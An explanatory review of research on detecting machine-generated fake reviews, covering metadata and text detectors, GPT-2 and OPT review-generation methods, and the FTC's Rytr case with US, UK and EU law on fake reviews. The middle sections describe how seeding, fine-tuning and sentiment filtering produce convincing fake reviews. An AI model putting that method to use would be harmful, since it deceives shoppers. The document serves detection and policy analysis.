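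Some commercial detectors have kept up better. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports a test on academic peer reviews in which Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged more than 90% of the AI-written reviews and none of the human-written ones. It also flagged a substantial share of reviews that people had written and then polished with AI.

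### What the metadata detector may have learned

The metadata detector learned something, but Tukmacheva and colleagues cannot show that it learned from metadata. They ran no ablation, an experiment that removes some of the inputs and measures how much accuracy falls. Comparing it with the text detector, fakeRoBERTa, does not isolate the effect of metadata either, because the two detectors also use different networks and the metadata detector trained for 30 epochs instead of five. If fakeRoBERTa failed to train, the ten-point gap between them mostly reflects that failure.

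The length of the review and the number of different words are especially hard to interpret because both describe the text, and the paper does not explain where these numbers came from for the generated reviews. If the researchers measured the generated texts, the detector may have learned only that GPT-J-6B's reviews are longer or more repetitive than human ones. In *MAGE*, texts from 27 models averaged 280 words, compared with 232 for human texts. If the researchers instead copied the numbers from a real account along with the rest of its profile, a 20-word review could have a recorded length of 150 words. The detector could catch that mismatch, but it would never occur on a real platform, which counts the words itself.

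The business category raises the same problem. If the category came with the random profile, a generated review of a dentist might be labelled "restaurant". This mismatch wouldn't occur on a real site, where the attacker posts the review on the dentist's own page.

The detector may also have used language as a shortcut. The real reviews are in many languages, while GPT-J-6B writes mainly in English. A real review in Vietnamese will often come with a profile from Vietnam, but a generated English review with a random profile will often have a country that does not match the language. The detector could therefore have gained accuracy from the country alone, without finding any link between people's education or work and their opinions. Training the same network on the text alone, then adding the country, and then adding education and employment would show what each contributes.

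Tukmacheva and colleagues also make detection easier by assuming that attackers fill in profiles at random. They argue that only administrators know users' demographic details, but they took those details from a dataset that anyone can download. Reviewers whom sellers recruit through Facebook or Telegram may also post from their own accounts, with genuine profiles.

### Honest reviews in the role of human spam

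The same weakness affects the experiment on "human spammers", which produced the highest accuracy in the study. Tukmacheva and colleagues present it as a test against people who write biased reviews for money, but they had no paid reviews. They took ordinary Google reviews and swapped some of the reviewers' profiles, which left the text as honest as before.

Their program goes through the reviews in random order. With a probability of two thirds, it leaves a review unchanged and labels it genuine. Otherwise it picks another user, chooses one of that user's reviews, swaps the two profiles and labels both reviews fake. Because each swap produces two fakes, the collection contains equal numbers of genuine and fake reviews on average.

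The procedure imitates someone posting from an account with another person's details. When a shopper praises headphones in return for a refund, the profile, the purchase and the writing style all belong to the same person, so the 66% accuracy is no evidence that the detector would catch that shopper.

The formula for choosing the second review also contradicts its description. The program is supposed to take the review most dissimilar to the first, but the formula selects the one with the largest dot product, which is generally the most similar. The dot product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds the results. If the first review has the vector (1, 0), a review with (0.9, 0.1) gives 0.9 and a very different one with (0, 1) gives 0, so the formula would select the more similar review.

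If the program followed the formula, it swapped similar reviews, which made the task harder than the researchers intended. The difference may have been small. The full Google collection has only about 2.5 reviews per user, so there were often few reviews to choose from.

The printed algorithm could also have made the task easier, because it swaps the vectors of the two texts but leaves the rest of each row in place. The recorded length, word count and business category would then still describe the review that was swapped out, which again gives the detector clues unrelated to the author. Tukmacheva and colleagues acknowledge that the connection between people's backgrounds and their reviews may be too weak for any model to find.

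### Judging reviewers by education and employment

A stronger connection would make the detector more accurate, but also more troubling to use. The detector would learn which kinds of people usually write which kinds of reviews, and would treat any departure from the pattern as a sign of fraud. An unemployed person whose family took them to an expensive restaurant could look suspicious, as could a retired builder who enjoys techno clubs. Their reviews are no less honest than anyone else's, and may be more useful to readers with similar backgrounds.

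The researchers do not report how often the detector wrongly flagged people of different countries, professions or levels of education. Without those figures, a platform could not tell whether most false positives came from particular groups. Removing the most sensitive features might not prevent such a bias, since education and profession are related to income, age and ethnicity.

Mitchell and colleagues and *MAGE* both cite research by Liang and others showing that several text detectors wrongly flag non-native English speakers more often than native speakers. A detector that also checks whether the language fits the country could count honest migrants' backgrounds against them twice.

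The method would also reduce every customer's privacy. To screen even a café review, a site would have to collect or buy data on the reviewer's degrees, job history and former places of residence, then store it securely and keep it up to date. Many customers would leave these fields blank, and Tukmacheva and colleagues do not explain how the detector should treat those who do.

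## Fake reviews from GPT-2 and other open models

Tukmacheva and colleagues steered GPT-J-6B with keywords and four example reviews. Other researchers have given open models a whole review as a starting point, fine-tuned them on large collections of reviews, or supplied only a review's first and last sentences. The two oldest of these studies used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model is now outdated, but the studies tested things the GPT-J-6B study did not, such as whether people could recognise the generated reviews.

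### A real review as the starting point

In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, Adelani, Mai and others set out to show that an attacker with little expertise could produce convincing reviews by combining free models. Earlier systems took more work. One from 2017 generated a review from a keyword and then replaced nouns that didn't suit the subject, and one from 2018 needed details such as the business's name, location and rating. Adelani and colleagues instead gave GPT-2 a real review with the desired sentiment as a "seed", generated new reviews from it, and used a second model to discard those with the wrong sentiment.

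They used the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as GPT-J-6B. OpenAI was still withholding the larger versions to prevent misuse. Fine-tuning took two weeks on 3.6 million Amazon reviews and five days on 560,000 Yelp reviews, so the attack required time as well as a suitable computer.

For each website, the researchers chose 1,000 seeds and generated 20 reviews from each. They then used a BERT classifier, which was 96% accurate on real reviews, to check whether each generated review had the same sentiment as its seed. The sentiment matched for 67.0% of the Amazon reviews and 67.7% of the Yelp reviews. A coin flip would match half the time, so the seed had only a modest influence on sentiment. But an attacker could easily discard the third of the reviews that didn't match.

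The filter should let few mistakes through. Let *p* be the share of generated Amazon reviews that truly have the seed's sentiment. If the classifier is also 96% accurate on generated text, the measured 67% consists of the true matches it recognised and the mismatches it wrongly accepted:

0.67 = 0.96 × *p* + 0.04 × (1 − *p*)

This gives *p* = 0.685, so about 98% of accepted reviews have the right sentiment (0.96 × 0.685 / 0.67). The true share may be lower, because generated reviews sometimes mix praise with complaints, which makes them harder to classify.

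The filter checks only sentiment. One seed review was about a shop that refused to take back a shirt with a hole in the sleeve. The fine-tuned model produced a complaint about a rude manager in a shop where the writer was picking up a blouse. Both are negative, so the generated review would pass. It might help someone who wanted to lower the shop's rating, but it would make little sense on the shirt's product page.

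Eighty volunteers rated the reviews for fluency on a scale of 1 to 5. The fine-tuned model's reviews averaged 3.23 for Amazon, where real reviews averaged 2.95, and 3.30 for Yelp, where real reviews averaged 3.49. The volunteers also tried to pick the one real review out of four. They succeeded 25.9% of the time for Amazon and 28.3% for Yelp, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The test was hard because the volunteers saw only the first three sentences of each review. It was also small, with 1,025 answers across four models and two websites, or about 128 for each combination, so any score between roughly 17% and 33% is consistent with guessing. Some volunteers may have had a slight ability that the test was too small to detect.

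Detectors did better than the volunteers but still made many mistakes. Adelani and colleagues measured each detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine reviews it flags. Guessing gives 50%. Grover, a detector of generated news, had a rate of 40.7%, and GLTR, which examines how predictable each word is, had 38.5%. OpenAI's GPT-2 detector had 23.5%, and combining all three lowered this only to 22.5%. On a site with 10,000 reviews, of which 1,200 are fake, a detector with a 22.5% error rate would catch 930 fakes and flag 1,980 genuine reviews, so about 68% of the reviews it flagged would be genuine.

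### The Amazon data set and fakeRoBERTa

Detectors can do much better on GPT-2's reviews if they are trained on them. Salminen, Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and used its output to train a detector, fakeRoBERTa, in *Creating and detecting fake reviews of online products* (2022). Tukmacheva and colleagues report that fakeRoBERTa was 96% accurate, while people did barely better than chance on the same task.

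Salminen and colleagues also released their data, which several later studies have reused. *High performance fake review detection using pretrained DeBERTa* describes a dataset of 40,000 reviews, split between real Amazon reviews and generated ones. According to *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, the aim was to obtain reviews that were definitely fake, rather than to study AI writing. Generating the reviews avoids having to prove that a person lied in one, which is usually difficult.

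The half of the data labelled real may include fake reviews, because it comes from a 2018 collection of Amazon reviews and sellers were already buying reviews by then. If Alma Economics' estimate that 11% to 15% of reviews are fake applied to this collection, more than 2,000 of the 20,000 "real" reviews would be fake, and fakeRoBERTa would have learned to classify them as real. Its 96% score therefore measures how well it recognises GPT-2's writing, and it could be much worse at recognising fake reviews that people were paid to write.

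Many signs of GPT-2's writing seem to survive machine translation. In *Ensemble learning approach for distinguishing human and computer-generated Arabic reviews*, Alhayan and Himdi (2024) used about 20,200 real and 20,200 generated Amazon reviews that other researchers had translated into Arabic with Google Translate. The source and size suggest that this is a translation of Salminen and colleagues' data, although some of the generated reviews came from ULMFiT, an older method. A detector based on AraBERT, an Arabic language model, was 90.0% accurate on the translated reviews.

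### How far the 96% carries over

Little direct evidence shows how well fakeRoBERTa detects reviews from other generators. A version that Tukmacheva and colleagues retrained on GPT-J-6B's reviews scored 50%, but its training had probably failed. Tests of similar detectors are more informative and suggest that changing the generator often affects detection less than changing the kind of text.

OpenAI's GPT-2 detector had an equal error rate of 23.5% on GPT-2's reviews, which corresponds to an accuracy of 76.5%. Gambetti and Han (2023), in *Combat AI With AI*, tested the same detector on restaurant reviews from the much larger GPT-3 and found an accuracy of 76.8%. They then fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a small open model, on such reviews and reached about 95%. In both studies, training a detector on the kind of review it had to classify removed most of the errors.

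*Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested detectors trained on ChatGPT's answers to questions. A RoBERTa detector had AUROCs of 0.976 to 0.993 on answers from five open models that were not in its training data. But on texts from a different collection, the AUROC of a detector based on DeBERTa fell to between 0.50 and 0.61, close to guessing, while one based on ELECTRA stayed above 0.90.

The RoBERTa detector in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, trained on reviews from six recent models, also scored above 99% on reviews from three new ones. The reviews from all nine models were generated with the same set of prompts, which probably helped. The detector's F1 score fell to between 30% and 41% on Reddit posts, news and film reviews from another collection.

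The exception is GPT-2, whose texts the detector recognised only about 5% of the time (a score of 0.046), although it recognised every text from ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the same set of film reviews. A detector trained on modern chatbots can therefore miss almost all texts from an old model, and one trained on GPT-2 may miss texts from modern chatbots.

Text from older models isn't always easier to detect. Alhayan and Himdi describe a study of hotel reviews from GPT-2, GPT-3 and the small open model TinyLlama in which GPT-2's reviews were the hardest to detect. A platform would have to test fakeRoBERTa on its own reviews, with text from several current models, before relying on the 96% figure.

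### When keywords lose the subject

Researchers also generate reviews as training data where labelled examples are scarce, such as in less studied languages. In *Data Augmentation for Fake Reviews Detection in Multiple Languages and Multiple Domains*, Liu and Poesio (2025) first gave GPT-2 the title and keywords of an existing review, but the output was often off topic. One original review complained that a shower handle kept falling off a tiled wall, while the generated review praised a gift for the writer's son, saying it was strong enough to hold a toddler's hand in place without slipping.

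The generated review kept some of the original vocabulary, since both texts are about something that should hold and not slip. But such words fit many products, and the model wrote about the wrong one. It also turned a complaint into praise. In the GPT-J-6B study, each prompt included four example reviews from the same business category, which gave the model more information about the subject than keywords alone would.

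Liu and Poesio replaced GPT-2 with OPT, an open model from Meta, for English reviews and a Chinese version of GLM for Chinese ones. They gave the models the first and last sentences of an existing review, rather than keywords, and the models wrote three sentences in between. For the English reviews, a separate program chose the most coherent of ten candidates for each new sentence.

Because the model and the input changed together, the improvement does not show that OPT was better than GPT-2 at following keywords. The researchers support their choice with BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences a text shares with a reference. GPT-2's example scored nearly zero and OPT's scored 0.28, but OPT's example included the original first and last sentences, which guaranteed some overlap.

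Reviews that stayed on topic could still be inaccurate. One original review described a book of stories about people who had to adjust to life in the US after working in Iraq and Afghanistan. OPT's version kept the opening sentence but then described the workers as Iraqis and Afghans. It also repeated the closing words. *Data Augmentation for Fake Reviews Detection* (Liu and Poesio, 2023), an earlier study of book reviews by the same researchers, had reported the same fault.

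### How much the generated reviews helped

To measure the benefit of the generated reviews, Liu and Poesio trained RoBERTa detectors with and without them and tested the detectors on existing reviews. Each generated review kept the label, fake or genuine, of the review it was based on.

| Test reviews | Language | Accuracy without generated reviews | Accuracy with them | Gain in percentage points |
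|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (books) | English | 70.00% | 77.65% | 7.65 |
| Yelp (hotels and restaurants) | English | 73.12% | 79.22% | 6.10 |
| DianPing (restaurants) | Chinese | 73.11% | 78.35% | 5.24 |
| DeRev (books) | English | 95.82% | 96.14% | 0.32 |

The paper's abstract gives larger gains, such as 10.9 percentage points for Amazon, but these are relative increases. The Amazon gain is 7.65 points from a base of 70, or 10.9%. The gains in the table are similar for English and Chinese, and for books and restaurants. The small gain on DeRev fits its high starting point. DeRev also has the most reliable labels of the four collections, since its fake reviews came from people who had confessed to writing them for money.

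Two of the gains come from very few reviews. The Amazon percentages correspond to 119 and 132 correct answers out of 170, a difference of 13 reviews. On DeRev, the detector went from 298 to 299 correct out of 311, a difference of one review, which could easily be chance.

The Yelp and DianPing tests were probably larger, but their accuracy scores make the detectors look better than they were. The detectors' other scores imply that about a third of the test reviews were fake, so labelling every review genuine would have been about 67% accurate. With the generated reviews added, the DianPing detector caught 51% of the fakes, up from 43%. Reviews in both collections were labelled fake only because the website's own filter had flagged them, so the detectors partly learned to copy the filters.

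A more serious problem is that information from the test reviews may have reached the detectors. Liu and Poesio fine-tuned the Chinese generator on all the DianPing reviews, including the fifth they later used for testing, and the 2023 study fine-tuned OPT on the entire Amazon collection. The generated reviews may therefore have contained phrases from the test reviews, along with the correct labels.

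This effect could be large in the best Amazon result. A detector trained on DeRev and 637 reviews generated from Amazon's book reviews reached 82.9%, compared with 70% for a detector trained on the Amazon originals. The test set contained 170 of the 700 originals. If each original produced one generated review, at least 107 of the 637 were generated from test reviews and had the same first and last sentences as those reviews. The detector could have recognised those sentences without learning anything about fake reviews in general.

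The 7.65-point gain came from a different detector, trained with only 195 generated reviews, and the paper does not specify whether any of these were generated from test reviews. The results make it plausible that generated reviews help, but a fair estimate would require keeping test reviews out of both the generator's training data and its inputs.

### What each method controls

Fine-tuning mainly controls style. Before Adelani and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, it sometimes wrote text that did not resemble a review. Fine-tuning raised its fluency rating for Yelp reviews from 2.70 to 3.30 but increased the share with the right sentiment only from 64.3% to 67.7%. The training data mixed positive and negative reviews without labels, so the model had no direct way to learn which kind to write.

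Keywords suggest a review's topic but do not guarantee it, as in the shower handle example. Their sentiment can also get lost when the model builds sentences around them. A whole review gives the model more context, but GPT-2 still changed the subject from a faulty shirt to a rude manager. Giving the model a review's first and last sentences keeps it on topic more reliably, but the output copies those sentences.

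A filter gave the most reliable control over sentiment in these studies. Adelani and colleagues also tried to control sentiment in an older kind of language model by fixing the value of one internal unit that tracks whether a text is positive or negative. Only about 70% of the resulting reviews had the right sentiment, compared with an estimated 98% after filtering. But a filter can only choose among reviews the model has already produced, so it cannot correct their topic or style.

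None of these methods checks the facts. Business owners and regular customers are well placed to notice errors, and a platform can make it easy for them to report one.

### Generated reviews as training data

How useful generated reviews are to a defender depends heavily on how they are labelled. When Liu and Poesio labelled every generated review as fake, whatever its source, accuracy on DianPing fell from 73.1% to 67.5%. The detector caught only 5% of the fakes, down from 43%, even though it was trained on far more reviews labelled fake.

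The detector probably did poorly because it had learned to recognise machine writing. DianPing's reviews date from 2011 to 2014, so people had almost certainly written the fakes in the test, and a detector relying on signs of a language model would classify them as genuine. The results were almost as poor when the researchers added only text based on fake reviews, so phrases copied from genuine reviews are less likely to have caused the problem.

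The same risk applies to any detector trained on data like Salminen and colleagues' collection, where every fake is machine-written. Generated text can supply examples of machine writing, but a platform still needs confirmed cases of fraud to train a detector of fake reviews. Generated reviews can at best add some variety to those cases.

A platform needs a fairly large set of machine-written reviews to train a detector. *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (2020) found that a RoBERTa detector needed several thousand examples to identify GPT-2's Amazon reviews with high accuracy. Generating that many takes few resources, but the examples also have to be varied. In *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, a detector trained on Google reviews, Reddit posts, news and film reviews scored above 95% on each of them, while one trained only on Google reviews failed on the other three.

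Adding real Amazon book reviews to the DeRev training set lowered accuracy from 95.8% to 94.2%. Liu and Poesio blame the quality of the Amazon collection, which includes text in other languages and passages that are not reviews.

Training data also goes out of date. *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) argues that new models appear too quickly to collect sample reviews from all of them, so it tests its detector on reviews from a model absent from the detector's training data. A platform can do the same by leaving one generator out of training and measuring how many of that generator's reviews the detector misses.

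Generated reviews that are published to train detectors could later be collected as examples of genuine customer opinion. To prevent this, Liu and Poesio suggest adding a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies the text as generated.

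## The Rytr review generator and the law on fake reviews

In April 2021, two years before the GPT-J-6B study, the AI writing service Rytr added a "Testimonial & Review" tool that generated reviews from keywords. Some subscribers generated tens of thousands of reviews with it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, banned Rytr from selling such tools in 2024 but lifted the ban a year later. The FTC's commissioners disagreed about whether a company should be held responsible for fake reviews that its customers could post using its software. The law is much clearer about businesses that write or buy fake reviews, which the US, the UK and the EU all prohibit.

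### What users typed and what came back

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Rytr offered 43 writing tools, including ones for emails, product descriptions and story plots. One subscription covered all of them and cost $9 a month for 100,000 characters of text or $29 for unlimited text. Rytr earned $3.8 million between June 2022 and May 2023, but the FTC does not say how much of this came from the review tool.

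To generate a review, the user chose a language and a tone, such as "formal" or "critical", and typed a name, a title or some keywords. The tool returned up to three versions. Rytr did not post the reviews, so a user who wanted to publish one had to copy it to a review site.

In one session, a user typed "Gucci GG Canvas Messenger Bag Replica Red 449172" as both the name and the title. The review recommended the bag for travel and said it was lightweight, held eight litres and had a scratch-resistant hard shell. The user supplied none of these details, and the hard shell contradicts the word "canvas" in the product's name.

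Other sessions produced invented experiences. When a user typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo", the generated review was by a supposed dog owner who said their pet was shedding less and had a shinier coat. A few words about a roof inspection produced a review by a supposed roofer who had used the company for over two years. Shoppers have no way to check these experiences, though they could check a product detail such as the capacity of a bag.

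Language models often invent details like these when the user gives them little information. All the FTC's examples had very short inputs, and the FTC does not say who typed them. The examples show that the tool made up missing details, but not how it handled detailed notes from someone who had bought the product.

### How many reviews subscribers generated

In December 2022, one Rytr subscriber generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches. This averaged about 53 an hour over the month, and the total was nearly three times the number of generated reviews in the GPT-J-6B study. Another subscriber generated over 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. A third generated hundreds for garage door repair companies in 13 cities, and a fourth, who had signed up with a business email address, generated thousands for a business of the same name.

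In total, 24 subscribers generated over 10,000 reviews each, 114 generated over 1,000 and 630 generated over 100. If the larger groups include the smaller ones, these 630 people generated at least

83,000 + 39,200 + (22 × 10,000) + (90 × 1,000) + (516 × 100) = 483,800 reviews.

The FTC did not show that anyone had posted any of the generated reviews. Users probably discarded many, since the tool offered several versions at a time. If the subscriber who generated 39,200 reviews of replica handbags and watches always asked for three versions, the reviews came from about 13,000 requests. Honest reviewing cannot explain even that number, because nobody has owned so many replicas. If Rytr kept copies of the reviews, investigators could have searched review sites for them, and a few matches would have made the case much stronger.

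### From complaint to reversal

The FTC announced the complaint and a proposed settlement in September 2024, as part of a group of cases called Operation AI Comply, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). By then Rytr had stopped offering the tool. The settlement barred Rytr from selling or promoting any service dedicated to generating reviews. The ban was set at 20 years, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

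The FTC approved the final order in December 2024 by a vote of three to two. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected mainly to the charge that Rytr had supplied the means of deception. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, focused on the unfairness charge. Holyoak also warned that settlements let the FTC advance theories that a court would probably reject, and that other companies then change their behaviour to avoid similar cases.

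Ferguson became chairman in 2025. That July, the White House published an AI Action Plan that told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC set the Rytr order aside on 22 December 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reports. Only Ferguson and Commissioner Mark Meador voted.

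In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC concluded that the facts in the original complaint did not amount to a violation, largely for the reasons Ferguson and Holyoak had given in 2024. The order contains no new evidence about Rytr. Because Rytr agreed to the settlement and its cancellation, no court ruled on the FTC's theories.

### Liability for supplying the tools of deception

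Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Deception normally requires a misleading statement, and the FTC did not accuse Rytr of making one. It relied instead on the "means and instrumentalities" doctrine, which makes a company liable for supplying others with the tools of deception.

Ferguson traces the doctrine to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a company that falsely labelled its clothing as wool. The shops that bought the clothing knew the truth, so the company had not deceived them. The court still held it responsible, because its labels enabled the shops to deceive the public. The FTC later used the doctrine against makers of punch boards, which shops used for illegal lotteries, and against organisers of pyramid schemes who gave false sales material to their recruits.

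In its 2025 order, the FTC said the doctrine can apply in at least three situations: the supplier provides deceptive marketing material, the product is inherently deceptive, or the supplier knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to deceive. It concluded that Rytr's conduct fitted none of them.

The FTC reasoned that Rytr's customers might have created some marketing material with the tool, but Rytr itself had not. Ferguson had compared Rytr with the makers of pencils, typewriters and word processors, which people can also use to write false reviews. The comparison is weak because the user supplied only a product name, and Rytr's software made up every false detail, such as the capacity of a handbag. Holyoak's argument that users decided whether to edit a draft and whether to post it is better, because a draft misleads nobody if it isn't posted.

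The FTC majority in 2024 relied heavily on the claim that the tool had almost no legitimate use. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2024) agreed that people would probably use it to produce misleading reviews more efficiently. Ferguson accepted that he might have supported the complaint if the majority's claim were true, so this part of the dispute was about facts rather than law. Someone who has bought a kettle can ask the tool for a draft, delete whatever is wrong and post an honest review. The FTC had no evidence that such use was rare. It counted the heaviest users but not the people who generated one or two reviews, so its figures cannot show what most users did.

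The evidence fits the knowledge requirement better. Rytr's records showed that one account generated 39,200 reviews of replicas in a month, and the FTC could have argued that this gave Rytr reason to suspect fraud. Ferguson cites a 1963 case in which a court held the clockmaker Waltham Watch Company liable because it knew another firm was using its trademark to deceive buyers and did nothing to stop it. But the FTC did not allege that Rytr knew what its subscribers did with the reviews, and it gave this omission as a reason for dropping the case in 2025. Earlier cases would have better supported a narrower complaint that Rytr kept serving a few dozen accounts that generated implausibly many reviews. The FTC would probably still have needed to show that some of the reviews reached the public.

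*Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024), by the software industry association SIIA, objected that the FTC had apparently never before applied the doctrine to a product with honest uses. The FTC (2024) replied to such comments that the case depended on its particular facts and that simply offering a review generator was not illegal. It cited the tool's unlimited output, the minimal input it required, and the subscribers who had generated thousands of reviews. However, most AI writing tools can produce a convincing review from a few words, so only the volume clearly separates Rytr from a general chatbot.

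### Whether selling the tool was unfair

The FTC's second charge was unfairness, which does not depend on a misleading statement. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

The FTC did not strictly need to find a published review, because likely injury is enough. Anyone who generated 39,200 reviews of replicas probably meant to publish some of them, and Alma Economics' shopping experiment showed that well-written fakes can influence what people choose. Holyoak objected that the law requires proof of harm rather than speculation. The objection has some force, since the 39,200 drafts could have led to thousands of published reviews or to none.

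Shoppers would also have struggled to avoid the injury if they were no better at recognising generated reviews than the volunteers in Adelani and colleagues' experiment. The dissenters focused instead on the tool's benefits, though the majority had denied that it had any. Holyoak suggested that a customer who read the dog shampoo draft might remember that their own dog was shedding more, and correct the review to warn others.

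That is plausible, but a customer who wants such help needs only a few drafts. Limiting reviews per account would have kept most of the benefit while stopping the heaviest users. Holyoak also saw a benefit in offering unlimited text across all of Rytr's tools, but Rytr could have limited reviews alone. The unfairness test therefore supports a restriction on bulk generation better than a complete ban.

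In a joint comment in 2024, three consumer groups asked the FTC to add such a restriction to the ban. It would have required Rytr to limit its output when a prompt was clearly meant for producing reviews in bulk. The FTC declined because it considered the ban broad enough. Hogan Lovells, the law firm that published *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, expects that after the reversal, the agency will require evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI product unfair.

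### When the tool is free and has no seller

Neither theory would help the FTC much if an attacker used a free model such as GPT-J-6B. EleutherAI released a general text generator with many honest uses and supplied no false marketing material with it. EleutherAI cannot see what users generate, so it would seldom have reason to know that one of them was planning fraud. To call the release unfair, the FTC would have to weigh the harm from fake reviews against the benefits of the whole model. Even if the FTC succeeded, its order could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

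Both theories could still apply to a company that builds a review service on a free model. A business that charged for GPT-J-6B's output through a web form would have customers, revenue and usage records, as Rytr did. A company that only rents out computers for running such models would be harder to hold liable, because its customers use them for many other purposes.

If someone runs the model privately, the law can act only against the people who post, sell or commission the reviews.

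### The US rule on fake reviews

The FTC unanimously adopted its rule on consumer reviews in August 2024, and it took effect on 21 October. Fake reviews were already illegal under section 5, but a Supreme Court decision had limited the FTC's power to recover money for consumers. According to the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), the rule makes it easier to obtain refunds and allows the agency to seek civil penalties.

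The rule prohibits a business from writing, creating or selling a review that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product or service, or what their experience of it was. This applies whether a person or a program wrote the text. The rule also prohibits a business from buying such reviews, or obtaining them from employees or their close relatives, if it knew or should have known that they were false.

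The FTC's rule bars businesses from offering a reward for a review on condition that it is positive or negative, even if the condition is only implied. The FTC gives the example of a restaurant that offers a $5 coupon to customers who describe "how much you loved your visit". Managers may not review their own company without disclosing their position, and a company may not present a review site that it controls as independent. The rule also bans buying or selling fake followers or likes in order to exaggerate someone's influence.

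A business that buys reviews does not have to investigate every one, but the FTC says in its guidance that it should look further if there are clear warning signs, such as reviews that appear too soon after purchase, arrive in unusually large numbers or describe the wrong product. A business that ignored such signs could be liable even if nobody had told it that the reviews were fake.

To obtain civil penalties, the FTC must also show that the business knew, or that the circumstances clearly implied it knew, that its conduct was unfair or deceptive and that the rule prohibited it. The maximum was $51,744 per violation when the FTC adopted the rule. It later rose to $53,088, the figure KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) still gave in August 2026. If a court counted each of 100 fake reviews as a violation, the maximum would be about $5.3 million. But courts decide how to count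 violations and can set much lower penalties.

Ordinary consumers are not liable under the rule. If an Amazon seller refunds a shopper in return for a five-star review, only the seller breaks the rule. Brokers are liable because they sell reviews, and so are people who write fake reviews as a business. A website that merely hosts reviews is exempt and has no duty under the rule to check whether they are genuine. Shoppers and competitors cannot use the rule to sue, so enforcement depends on the authorities.

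The rule does not settle whether a company like Rytr is liable. It defines a consumer review as one that someone has submitted to a website and the website has published. Such a company sells text that may never be published, so it does not clearly "create" or "sell" a review in this sense. A trade association asked the FTC to confirm that the law does not expressly make companies liable for assisting someone else's violation, but the agency declined to address the question.

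### The bans in the UK and the EU

The UK places more responsibility on review sites. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer protection provisions took effect in April 2025, bans businesses from submitting or commissioning fake reviews and from concealing that a reviewer received an incentive. It also requires any business that publishes reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake ones. A site that fails to look for fakes can therefore break the law even if it had no part in writing them.

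The Act also bans offering businesses services that facilitate fake reviews. This clearly covers the brokers who sell reviews through Facebook groups. It could also cover a generator advertised to businesses that want fake praise, although a general writing tool with a review option would be a harder case. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law, can decide whether a company has broken these rules and fine it without first going to court.

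EU law has prohibited businesses from submitting or commissioning false reviews since May 2022, under changes to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Sites that provide access to reviews must tell consumers whether and how they check that reviewers have used or bought the product. They may not claim that reviews come from real customers unless they have taken reasonable steps to check. A site that openly does no checking can therefore comply with these provisions, but it would probably break UK law.

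| | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Business that buys fake reviews** | Liable if it knew or should have known | Liable | Liable |
| **Site that only hosts reviews** | Exempt | Must take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fakes | Must disclose whether and how it checks reviewers |
| **Company that helps others to post fakes** | Liable if it sells reviews; unclear if it only supplies a tool | Liable if it offers businesses a service that facilitates fake reviews | No specific ban on supplying tools |
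| **Maximum penalty** | $53,088 per violation | 10% of worldwide turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher | Set by each country; at least 4% of turnover in the countries affected for some cross-border cases |

### Enforcement against fake reviews

The FTC sent warning letters to ten companies on 22 December 2025, the day it set the Rytr order aside. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* describes them as the first public enforcement of the rule, 14 months after it took effect. The FTC did not name the companies. The template for the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025) gives the example of paying employees to obtain five-star reviews from friends and family. In it, the FTC asks the company to describe within five business days how it plans to comply, but makes no formal finding that the company broke the rule.

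The FTC had already brought a case in 2025 against NextMed, a telemedicine company that sold weight-loss programmes, accusing it of using fake reviews, misleading prices and deceptive weight-loss claims. The warning letters were the first public use of the new rule, so the NextMed case must have relied on other law.

In April 2026, the FTC brought a case against TruHeight, which sold supplements that it claimed would make children and teenagers taller. According to the FTC, the company used reviews by its employees and suppliers, and offered customers free products or discounts for five-star reviews. Frankfurt Kurnit's *It's a Tall Tale* reports that one employee's testimonial claimed growth of twelve inches in six months. The company also allegedly ran fake social media profiles that posted software-generated comments on its Facebook and Instagram pages. Those comments are the closest thing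 to AI-written reviews in these US cases, although the software may not have been a language model.

TruHeight and its two principals agreed to pay $750,000, according to MyChesCo's *FTC Bars TruHeight Growth Claims, Imposes $750,000 Payment*. The settlement also covers the health claims, so the amount does not show what the fake reviews alone would have cost.

A larger case followed on 11 May 2026, when the Justice Department, acting for the FTC, and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a company near Chicago. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that the company created thousands of online listings for local repair firms that did not exist. The addresses given for two electrical companies were those of a doughnut shop and a wine bar. The authorities estimate that the scheme has deceived well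 over 100,000 consumers since 2018 and taken tens of millions of dollars from them.

The company's owner, employees, relatives or others acting for it allegedly wrote the five-star reviews. They invented customers and gave some of them photographs of real people, including a professor in North Carolina. Many of these supposed customers had reviewed several of the company's listings around the country at about the same time. Two were not in the company's customer database. Records like these can expose a fake review even if it is well written.

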